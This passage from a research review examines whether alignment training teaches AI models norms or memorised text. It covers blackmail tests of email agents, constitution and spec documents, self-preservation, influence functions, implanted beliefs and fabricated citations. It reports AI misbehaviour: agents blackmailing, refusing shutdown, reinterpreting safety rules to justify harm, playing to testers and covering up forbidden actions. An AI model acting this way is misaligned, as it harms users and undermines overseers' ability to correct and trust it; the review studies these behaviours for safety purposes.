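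They then generated new answers with instructions added to the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to keep to society's rules while arguing against unjust ones, and removed the instructions before training. These answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas earlier ones had often just ignored the bad option. Training on the best set cut misbehaviour to about 3%. The pattern was similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

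The plain examples may have taught so little partly because an agent can avoid blackmail without having anything against it. It might not have noticed the affair, or might not have seen how to use it. If training works by selecting a persona, an answer that considers blackmail and rejects it is much stronger evidence of an honest character than one that ignores the opportunity.

However, the added instructions changed the AI's actions as well as the reasons it gives. In a published example, the AI plans to document the situation and object openly to the unfair measure its employer is using to judge it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better examples of what to do.

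### Advice to someone else with a dilemma

The researchers also wrote conversations in which the user has the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant has no tools and no stake in the outcome. The table compares these conversations with the near-copies of the test.

| Data used to finetune Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour (%) |
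|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Near-copies of the test, AI declines (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Near-copies, AI declines with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3 |
| Near-copies, AI declines with ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | 1 |
| Advice to users with dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1 |
| Advice, without the step that improves the questions | 2 |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the answers | 19 |

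In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, three million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour than models trained on either amount of near-copies. Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The Sonnet 4 experiment is better evidence because the two released models differ in many other ways.

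The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. To produce each answer, Claude first wrote a draft while instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match it as closely as possible. When the rewriting step was skipped, the model still trained on advice about ethical dilemmas, but misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly below the 22% with no training.

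So advice about ethics is not enough. Rewriting the advice may have helped by giving better reasons, but it may also have made the advice sounder, more consistent or closer in tone to the character Anthropic wanted. The experiment supports the claim that the quality of the answers matters a great deal and that good answers in this field tend to contain reasons. This is a weaker claim than Kutasov and colleagues' summary that reasons matter more than actions.

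### Documents about a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues next taught the reasons through documents. They trained a base model on synthetic articles discussing the constitution and stories about AIs that follow it, then finetuned the model on a small, general set of conversations. A large set of documents with an emphasis on stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% for Sonnet 4 because the test was different and the model had much less post-training, so the two experiments do not show whether documents or advice work better.

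Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. They narrated what the AI was thinking, for example how it handled self-criticism or set boundaries. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers wrote the stories to model good mental health, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect. The stories focused on an AI making decisions, unlike the rewritten novels that Tice and colleagues used with less success.

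To test whether the format mattered, the researchers turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's content. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and made up fewer details about it than models trained on the conversations. Their results were much closer on open-ended questions about values. One proposed explanation is that a model has learned most of its facts from documents, so it readily adds a new document's content to what it knows. A conversation may instead teach it that the assistant tends to make such claims when asked.

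Google DeepMind reached a less favourable view of documents with Gemini 3 Flash. Finetuning on conversations improved results on all its tests of good conduct, while midtraining on documents improved results on most of them and often added to the benefit of finetuning. Documents were much better at teaching the model to list the desired traits, but early versions that could list the traits did not reliably show them in conversation. The team saw no benefit from documents for weeks, and training on them often damaged the model's other abilities. The team had also rewritten its conversations using a method modelled on Anthropic's, so the results compare two formats and do not isolate the effect of reasons.

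### Whether the effect lasts through reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a smaller Claude model in situations designed to teach harmlessness. Three of the versions had already been trained on documents about the constitution, and these kept their advantage over the fourth. The researchers conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects.

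This is a favourable test because the later training rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described. In OpenAI's experiment the average effect on agents' behaviour disappeared, but the later training did not target good conduct and the documents were not based on a constitution. It is therefore unclear from these two results whether reasons last longer than examples, or whether any document's effect lasts when later training rewards the conduct it describes. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

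Another of their experiments improved behaviour without adding any reasons. They took conversations used in reinforcement learning and left the users' harmful requests unchanged, but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the requests. Misbehaviour on the email tests then fell somewhat faster during training. Perhaps the model had learned to be careful only in plain chats, and more varied prompts made it careful in other settings too. If so, more varied examples may provide some of the benefit that seems to require reasons.

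### One set of cheeses, two values

The other Anthropic study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), separates examples from the reasons for them more directly. It trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, which sets out how a developer wants a model to behave, and then finetuned them on examples.

Suppose a developer finetunes a model on conversations in which the assistant says it prefers cream cheese to Brie. Cream cheese is cheaper, so the assistant may care about affordability. Cream cheese is also associated with America and Brie with France, so it may care about supporting American culture. Or it may just like cream cheese. All three explanations predict the finetuning data equally well, and more examples of the same kind would not help the model distinguish between them.

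Li and colleagues wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one of the specs, then trained both on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the conversations showed these values less strongly.

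That last comparison is important because documents praising America might make a model pro-American whatever cheese it prefers. If the reason really changes what the model learns from the examples, the documents and the cheese conversations together should do more than the sum of their separate effects. Baines and colleagues checked this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* by computing

interaction = T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

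where T is how strongly a model shows the value. For example, suppose a model picks the cheaper item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% after the cheese conversations, 65% after the documents and 85% after both (the numbers are made up). The separate gains of 5 and 15 points add up to 20, but the combined gain is 35, so the interaction is 15 points. The table shows what Baines and colleagues found in six models, in percentage points.

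| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4 | +16 |
| Gemma | +12 | +4 |
| OLMo | −1 | +9 |
| Qwen | −3 | +2 |
| Mistral Nemo | +20 | +1 |
| Granite | +8 | +6 |

Six of the twelve effects were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five could easily have been due to chance. Llama, the family used in the original experiment, showed a large effect for one value and none for the other. In three of the models, documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues call the effect "small and inconsistent" at this scale. They had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained each version only once, so the individual figures are rough. The cheese experiment shows that a reason can determine how an example generalises, but a developer could not rely on this.

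A model can also learn to give a reason that has little to do with its choices. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained on constitutions that gave different motivations for their rules. When asked why they had chosen an American company or cheese, some models cited the rule that told them to, while others talked about keeping jobs and money in America. The motivation changed these explanations, which is a much smaller effect than changing what a model does in a new situation.

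### A spec about being replaced

Li and colleagues then tested their method on the email agent. Their spec about self-preservation explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI that knows little about its situation should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They began with finished assistants to see whether the method would improve models already in use.

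The models were trained on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then finetuned on single-turn conversations that followed it. The comparison model was finetuned only on the conversations, with written reasoning included, a method based on part of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Baines and colleagues later retested the released models, and the table gives both sets of results.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B, reported (%) | Qwen2.5 32B, tested again (%) | Qwen3 32B, reported (%) | Qwen3 32B, tested again (%) |
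|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The documents greatly reduced misbehaviour in Qwen2.5, and Baines and colleagues found nearly the same effect when they trained the model themselves. In Qwen3, most of the reduction came from the conversations, and the documents lowered misbehaviour by only another 3 points in the repeated test.

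The comparison model was also trained on many reasons, since its conversations included written reasoning in line with the spec. The result therefore shows that documents explaining a spec can help even when the examples already contain reasoning. Training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning also worked better than training only on conversations with reasoning. This could help developers who avoid training on a model's reasoning so that they can keep monitoring it for bad intentions.

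The documents helped less as the amount of finetuning increased. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same level of behaviour. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the conversations had no reasoning, and about a tenth as many when they did. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did as well without the documents, but by then both versions had almost stopped misbehaving, so the test could no longer show a difference. These fractions also don't count the documents themselves.

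### Rules, more rules and explained rules

A spec can list rules or explain the values behind them, and developers have mostly chosen between the two on philosophical grounds. One argument for explaining values is that a model that understands the reason for a rule can work out what to do when no rule applies. An objection is that values are vague, and a model can interpret them to suit itself.

Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another split each rule into many subrules, and a third explained the reasons for each rule at the same length as the subrules. The amount of training was the same for all three, so the comparison controls for the volume of text, which few other experiments on reasons do.

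Both longer specs led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules. Explanations were clearly better than subrules at preventing "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. The table shows how often policy misuse occurred.

| Spec | Qwen2.5 32B (%) | Qwen3 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with explanations | 2 | 0 |

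The models misused bare rules most, so the worry that values would be easier to twist than rules seems to have been wrong here. A rule such as "protect the company's data" might seem to justify blackmailing the person who is about to delete it, unless the model has been taught what the rule is for. But Qwen3 rarely misused its rules under any of the specs, and policy misuse is only one of the ways a model can justify doing harm. Subrules also helped, so a developer who has no good explanation for a rule can still gain something by covering more cases.

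### Documents and conversations about animals

Developers already train their models extensively against blackmail and sabotage, so it is hard to tell what any new text has added. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied compassion for animals because ordinary post-training does little to address it. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents, or on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The documents were written as reports from institutions. They presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making and claimed that helpful, honest and harmless AIs naturally develop it, but they never told the model to care about animals.

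On 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and imaginary species, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. But the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant training, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million from the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute the higher score to the format. The documents also relied more on evidence that compassion works well than on moral arguments for it, so the study provides little evidence about ethical reasons.

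The advantage soon disappeared with training on unrelated instructions. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000. The effects Tice and colleagues found lasted much better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest this is because they added their documents to a finished assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model.

Two further results suggest that the model had learned something broader than facts about animals. Documents that connected compassion with AI assistants worked better than documents about animal welfare that didn't mention AI. Training on animal welfare documents also made the model more compassionate towards people than training on documents about urban density did, even though the animal welfare documents never mentioned people. This difference remained after further finetuning, though the test had only 15 questions.

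The score also varied with the model that wrote the documents. With the same templates, documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, while those by two other models led to 37.3% and 38.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, and it may have given higher marks to a style that the trained model had picked up from Gemini's documents.

### How far the advantage of reasons extends

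Several kinds of evidence suggest that explanations help, and no single flaw accounts for all of them. Response quality is a serious alternative explanation for the results with advice, but it does not easily explain why documents explaining a rule reduced policy misuse more than documents listing subrules. The weak replication of the cheese experiment is evidence against the idea that reasons reliably change what examples teach, but not against the large effect in Qwen2.5. No study has yet compared two sets of examples with the same actions, length and amount of rewriting, where only one set includes reasons.

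The narrow range of tests is a bigger problem. Both Anthropic studies depend heavily on a few invented scenarios in which an AI could take an unethical shortcut, and the spec that worked so well on Qwen2.5 was about the same motive that the test brings out. Anthropic's broader assessment gives some protection against this, as does the fact that the Claude models in the experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues still say that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, even in Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaves in these scenarios. Baines and colleagues found that a small share of conflicting examples in finetuning can undo much of the benefit.

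Experience since then has been mixed. Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. In December 2026, seven months after both studies appeared, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

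This is a general assessment by someone who sees a lot of unpublished evidence, and it does not compare training with and without reasons. Explanations could generalise better than bare examples and still not generalise far enough. Teaching a model why blackmail is wrong improved its behaviour in other invented dilemmas, but none of these experiments tested whether it also made the model more honest about a bibliography.

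## How to tell a learned norm from memorised text

A model that behaves well in a few invented dilemmas may have learned a norm, or it may have memorised text that resembles the dilemmas. Researchers can investigate which by tracing the behaviour back to the training text, or by changing the situation to see whether the behaviour persists. Both methods require a clear definition of memorisation.

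### Two measures of memorisation

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable if a model, picking the most likely token at each step, completes it word for word when given the text that came before it in training. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the number is extractable if the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789". By this test GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and passages were easier to extract when they appeared more often in the training data or when the prompt was longer. In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, GPT-J completed 33% from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

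Some text is easy to guess, so a correct completion doesn't always come from memory. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages that Olmo 2 32B had trained on with similar passages dated after its training data ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Many statements of moral rules are short and conventional, so a model may finish one correctly without having memorised any particular document.

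A model can also store text that it almost never reproduces. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, in the sense that it gave those passages a higher probability than any passage in a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% of the novel would reliably appear within 100,000 attempts. So a model's failure to recite a rule is poor evidence that it has not memorised it.

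Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure how much a model's performance on a text depends on having trained on that text:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in document x that a model predicts correctly. For each dataset, the researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models. A news item printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65. A notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the models that weren't trained on it were trained on many nearly identical notices.

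A code of conduct copied by a thousand universities would be easy to extract but would score close to zero on this measure. A norm learned from thousands of different documents would be just as hard to detect this way, because removing any one of them would change very little. To find a norm, researchers would have to remove a whole class of documents and measure how the model behaves, rather than how well it predicts the text. Tice and colleagues came close to this when they filtered out discussion of AI.

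### How much text a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small models on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters could then hold

8 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes

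Developers have trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues put at about 7 terabytes. That is only 3.7 bits per token, a plausible size for compressed text. The model could store at most about 0.05% of this data word for word, even in compressed form.

The estimate is rough. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that used invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels, which would reduce the share to about 0.01%. Repetition raises the share, because a repeated passage needs storing only once. That is probably how GPT-J could reproduce 1% of a dataset about 300 times its estimated capacity.

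The other 99.95% of the text did not necessarily become norms. A model may keep almost nothing from a document, or only a little grammar or a fact about Portugal. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual passages until their capacity is full and then rely more on patterns that many passages share. But they define generalisation as information about the process that produced the data, and for web text that process includes people committing fraud as well as people condemning it.

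The limit doesn't prevent a model from memorising rules, either. At 3.7 bits per token, a 3,000-token code of conduct takes up about 11,000 bits. If the model stored nothing else, it would have room for 2.6 million different codes.

### Tracing a response to its training text

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. This avoids training the model again for every document. The usual formula is

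influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, z is a training document, and f is the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain reply. ∇f(θ) lists how much f would rise with a small increase in each parameter, and ∇L(z, θ) lists the same for the loss on the document. The minus sign reflects that training lowers the loss. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

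Suppose a model has two parameters, and f is the log-probability of an honest reply. The slopes of f are 2 and 1, and the slopes of the document's loss are −3 and 1. Without the Hessian, the document's influence is −(2 × −3 + 1 × 1) = 5, so it seems to encourage honesty. If the total loss has a curvature of 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, we divide each term by its curvature. The influence becomes −(2 × −3/10 + 1 × 1/1) = −0.4, so the document slightly discourages honesty. Nobody can compute the full Hessian for billions of parameters, so every result for a large model depends on an approximation.

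Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the method up to a model with 52 billion parameters. In one example, an early version of Anthropic's assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it enjoyed living and learning. In a model with 810 million parameters, the texts that most influenced this reply shared only a few words or phrases with it. One was a political report about a government that had "no right to continue existing".

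In the 52-billion-parameter model, the influential texts shared a theme instead. The most influential was a scene in which the spaceship computer Hal seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave, followed by a story about a man close to death in the desert. For two replies in which the assistant played a dangerous AI, nearly all the most influential texts were articles about the risks of powerful AI.

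The method can detect copying. When Grosse and colleagues had the model complete six famous quotations, the most influential texts always contained the quotation. They found no such matches for ordinary replies, where the influence was spread over very many documents. The refusal to be shut down therefore looks like fairly abstract imitation. This somewhat supports the view that stories about AI shape an assistant's conduct, although the man in the desert fits better with the view that models learn from characters of every kind. However, the researchers calculated influence using the pretrained model, while the replies came from a finetuned one, so the method could not show what finetuning contributed.

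A year later, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how language models recall facts with how they work out answers. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were among the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with others, often because it explained the method or contained code for it.

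If a model has learned a norm against falsifying figures, the same training documents should contribute to its honest answers about hospital waiting times, laboratory results and tax returns. If each answer depends on different documents about its own subject, the model has probably learned separate facts about what people in each field ought to do.

### Attribution for harmful behaviour

Influence scores can be wrong, so they need checking. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick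 whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes one way to check an attribution method, which is to add known harmful examples to the finetuning data and test whether the method ranks them highest. Developers face a harder problem because they don't know beforehand which documents caused the harmful behaviour.

Retraining the model without some of its data is a stronger check. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, finetuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They scored each example's influence, removed a fifth of the data and trained the model again, 12 times for each version. The rate fell to about 40% when they removed the most influential fifth and rose to almost 55% when they removed the least influential. Removing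 a random fifth made hardly any difference, and neither did removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful, which suggests that how bad a text looks is a poor guide to how much bad behaviour it teaches.

The scores were useful, but they did not isolate a few examples that caused the misalignment. A random 5% of the data had about as much effect as all of it. Paulo and colleagues also found that models from different families partly disagreed about which examples mattered most. The model had apparently learned something that nearly all the examples shared. A model would have to learn a good norm in the same way for the norm to be more than a memory of certain texts.

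Researchers can also look for what the examples have in common inside the model. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trace training examples to readable rules that summarise how a model makes safety decisions. They found that a single example routinely affects several features, and their method can identify examples that mainly affect an unintended feature. Vetter and colleagues traced features for villainous characters to web text. Their results are another reason for caution, because the features that changed most during harmful finetuning were no more likely than others to cause misalignment when the researchers steered the model with them.

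### Six ways to change the situation

Researchers can run behavioural tests without access to the training data, which few developers publish. In the earlier hospital example, the true average wait is 38 minutes and the hospital gets a bonus for anything below 30. Suppose a model has often read that hospital staff must report waiting times accurately. A memoriser has stored this text and behaves well only when something prompts it to recall that text, whereas a norm-holder avoids false reports in general. The table shows what to expect from each.

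| What changes | Task | Memoriser | Norm-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Get the wait figure into shape for Friday", with the target shown | Enters 29, since nothing recalls the rule | Enters 38 |
| Format | Write a program that fills in the monthly report | Caps every figure at 29 | Passes on the measured figures |
| Language | The same request in Portuguese | Enters 29 if it knows the rule only in English | Enters 38 |
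| Cost | The honest figure will lose the bonus and three jobs | Switches to 29 as the stakes rise | Enters 38 |
| Competing instruction | A manager orders a figure below 30 | Obeys, perhaps after reciting the rule | Refuses to enter a false figure |
| Persona | Act as Max, an administrator who never misses a target | Enters 29 | Talks like Max, but enters 38 |

No single row is decisive. A failure in Portuguese may only mean that the model reads Portuguese badly, so the test should first require it to summarise the request correctly. An honest program may only reflect a habit of copying a column of numbers. The competing-instruction test is hard to interpret for norms that an employer may legitimately override, such as a rule about which crew to hire. It is clearer for a norm against falsifying a public report, because few people would accept an order to do that. In the persona test, the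 report has to be real within the task, because writing a scene in which Max lies breaks no norm against lying.

Some of these changes have already exposed limits in trained behaviour. Raising the cost did so in the dispatch experiment, and changing the AI's name did so in a test of Claude Sonnet 4. There is some reason for optimism about changes of language, since Grosse and colleagues found that the influence of training examples carried over between languages better in larger models.

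The tests also need two controls. In one, the true wait is 29 minutes, so that a model that has merely learned to distrust convenient figures gives the wrong answer. The other is a model that has not trained on the relevant text. This applies the logic of counterfactual memorisation to conduct:

effect of the text = p(honest report | trained with it) − p(honest report | trained without it)

If the model has only memorised the training text, this difference should be large when the prompt resembles that text and shrink towards zero as the prompt becomes less similar. If the model has learned the norm, the difference should remain large until the model can no longer interpret the task. If both models always report honestly, training on the text may have had no effect on how the model reports, however well it can recite the text.

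Showing that a model passes also takes many trials. If a model enters the honest figure in all 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 false reports in a million.

### How deeply a model holds what it has learned

The most thorough tests of this kind concern facts. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents containing false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. They define belief depth by whether a model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny, and whether it represents the claim internally as it represents true statements.

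Their claims varied in plausibility. Some were false accounts of events after the model's training data ended, so nothing the model had read contradicted them. Others were false accounts of earlier events, technical errors such as Roman concrete absorbing methane to repair itself, and obvious falsehoods such as an inverse cube law of gravity. The model generally kept believing all but the most obvious falsehoods under scrutiny. When the researchers told it that its finetuning had included something false and to answer from first principles, it believed the claims only slightly less. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

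The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. These probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a mix of implanted and ordinary claims, to find any signal that still separated false from true. The stricter probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe the claims they caught. The synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than normal web text does, so the probes may have detected traces of that style rather than disbelief.

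Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test normative beliefs. Their first two properties apply easily to norms, since a norm should also affect related tasks and withstand argument. The internal test is harder to adapt, because a probe might show that a model represents falsifying a figure as wrong, but a model can judge an act wrong and do it anyway.

### Why statements are weak evidence

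Testing for norms is difficult mainly because a model's actions can differ from its answers, and the easiest tests are questions. A model that has memorised text and a model that has learned the norm will both answer that falsifying a waiting time is wrong. If each gives that answer 99% of the time, the answer is no evidence of which kind of model is being tested.

A model's actions can help show whether it has learned a norm or memorised text. Suppose, using made-up rates, that a model that has learned the norm enters the honest figure in 95% of a varied set of tasks, and one that has memorised text does so in 40%. Each honest entry then multiplies the odds in favour of a norm by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. Five in a row multiply the odds by about 75, if the tasks are different enough to count as independent. Five versions of the same question would provide much less evidence, even if the model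 chose an action each time.

Experiments covered earlier show that a model's statements can be misleading evidence of what it has learned. Two models could quote the charter equally well and differ enormously in how often they followed it, and Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits they were supposed to have without showing them. A model can also deny a claim it has learned to use. A developer who heard the model trained on the inverse cube law call it false would have concluded that the training had failed, although the model still used the law in physics problems.

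Multiple-choice dilemmas are a partial improvement because the model has to choose. But choosing the letter next to "report it to a supervisor" is still close to stating what one ought to do. Better tests never mention the norm and have the model write the actual report, program or email. These tests take longer to build and grade, which probably explains why so much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

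Even in a realistic task, a capable model may recognise that an invented hospital is a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Its action is then no better evidence of a learned norm than what it says. Attribution might help to detect this. If the documents that most influence the honest entry are about how researchers evaluate AI, rather than about honesty or record-keeping, the good result should count for less.

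### Whether a norm is only a broad pattern

A sceptic could accept all these tests and still object to the word "norm". They would argue that a model that passes has only learned a broad statistical pattern, built from thousands of associations between situations and responses, and contains no rule or commitment to one. Calling the pattern a norm would therefore make it sound more principled than it is.

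The objection may well be right about what is inside the model, but the tests remain almost as useful. A hospital considering an assistant needs to know whether it will falsify figures in tasks nobody has tried. A pattern helps predict this if it holds across wordings, formats, languages, incentives, orders and personas, but not if it holds only in chat. This is why the definition of a learned norm requires a stable disposition but no particular reason behind it.

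The reply is weaker for cases that researchers haven't tested. Two patterns can agree in every tested case and disagree in the next one, as the charter and the profit motive did when a voyage brought them into conflict. A model's internal structure also affects how it will respond to further training. If one internal direction supports honest conduct in every setting, a small amount of bad finetuning could weaken it everywhere, but if honesty consists of many separate habits, the same finetuning might damage only a few of them. Two models with identical test results could therefore need different safeguards, and one way to tell them apart is to test them again after a little more training.

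## Fabricated sources as a test case

A norm against inventing sources is easier to test than most norms, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Criticism of the practice on the web may teach a model to avoid it, but this depends partly on why models invent sources, since criticism can address only some of the causes.

### The form of a reference and the fact it states

A language model learns the form of a reference thoroughly in pretraining, because nearly every academic paper repeats that form dozens of times. But the model can't infer from any pattern whether a certain botanist published a paper on slate-roof mosses in 1987, and the training text may mention that paper only once.

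Early tests found this mixture of correct form and false content. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that Walters and Wilder checked 636 references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied for short literature reviews in 2023. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) adds that the invented references always named real journals but gave titles of articles that don't exist.

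Even honest scholars may contribute to the problem. Scholars who don't know of a source for a sentence usually cut the sentence or look for one, so the published paper shows only the sources they found. A model trained on millions of such papers gets almost no practice with cases where a writer wants a reference and has none.

### Why a model that fits its training text makes errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining produces false statements even if every statement in the training text is true. They start with an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements to be judged come from the training text, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. A base model can act as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set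 threshold. Then

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in judging) − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and their actual share of the text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. The factor of two arises because someone who guesses is wrong half the time when judging yes-or-no questions, but almost every time when writing a birthday.

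The bound for facts that follow no pattern depends on how many of them appear only once. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays ten times. Five mentions give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two local obituaries each give the birthday of someone who appears nowhere else. Two of the ten mentions give a birthday that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. This rate estimates how often a new question will concern someone whose birthday the text never mentioned. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

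The guarantee needs a lot of data. With a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem's correction terms (leaving out δ) lower the guaranteed error rate to about 18% for 100 million mentions and about 8% for a million.

References are less arbitrary than birthdays, because a model that knows an author's field can guess some of the words in a title. The theorem therefore gives no figure for invented references. But a partly correct title still doesn't match any real paper, and other studies have also found that obscurity matters. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes work in economics in which references became less reliable as prompts grew more specialised.

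The proof doesn't depend on whether the training text approves of inventing facts. An editorial against fake references doesn't help a model tell real titles from false ones, so it doesn't change the bound. Text that admits ignorance can lower the bound, because Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid answer. Their singleton rate is the number of facts stated once divided by the number of all examples, including those that say "I don't know". If ten more examples answered a question about a birthday this way, the rate in the small example would fall from 2 in 10 to 2 in 20. The benefit to users would depend on which questions those examples answered. If they were spread evenly across all the questions, the model would also learn to say "I don't know" about well-known birthdays, such as Einstein's.

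The theorem is less informative about what counts as true. It extends an earlier framework in which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact is whatever the source of the documents contains. By that definition, a model that repeats a bogus citation from its training text has made no error. Kalai and colleagues treat false statements in the training text as a separate cause of errors, which would add to the errors they derive.

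### Why the habit survives later training

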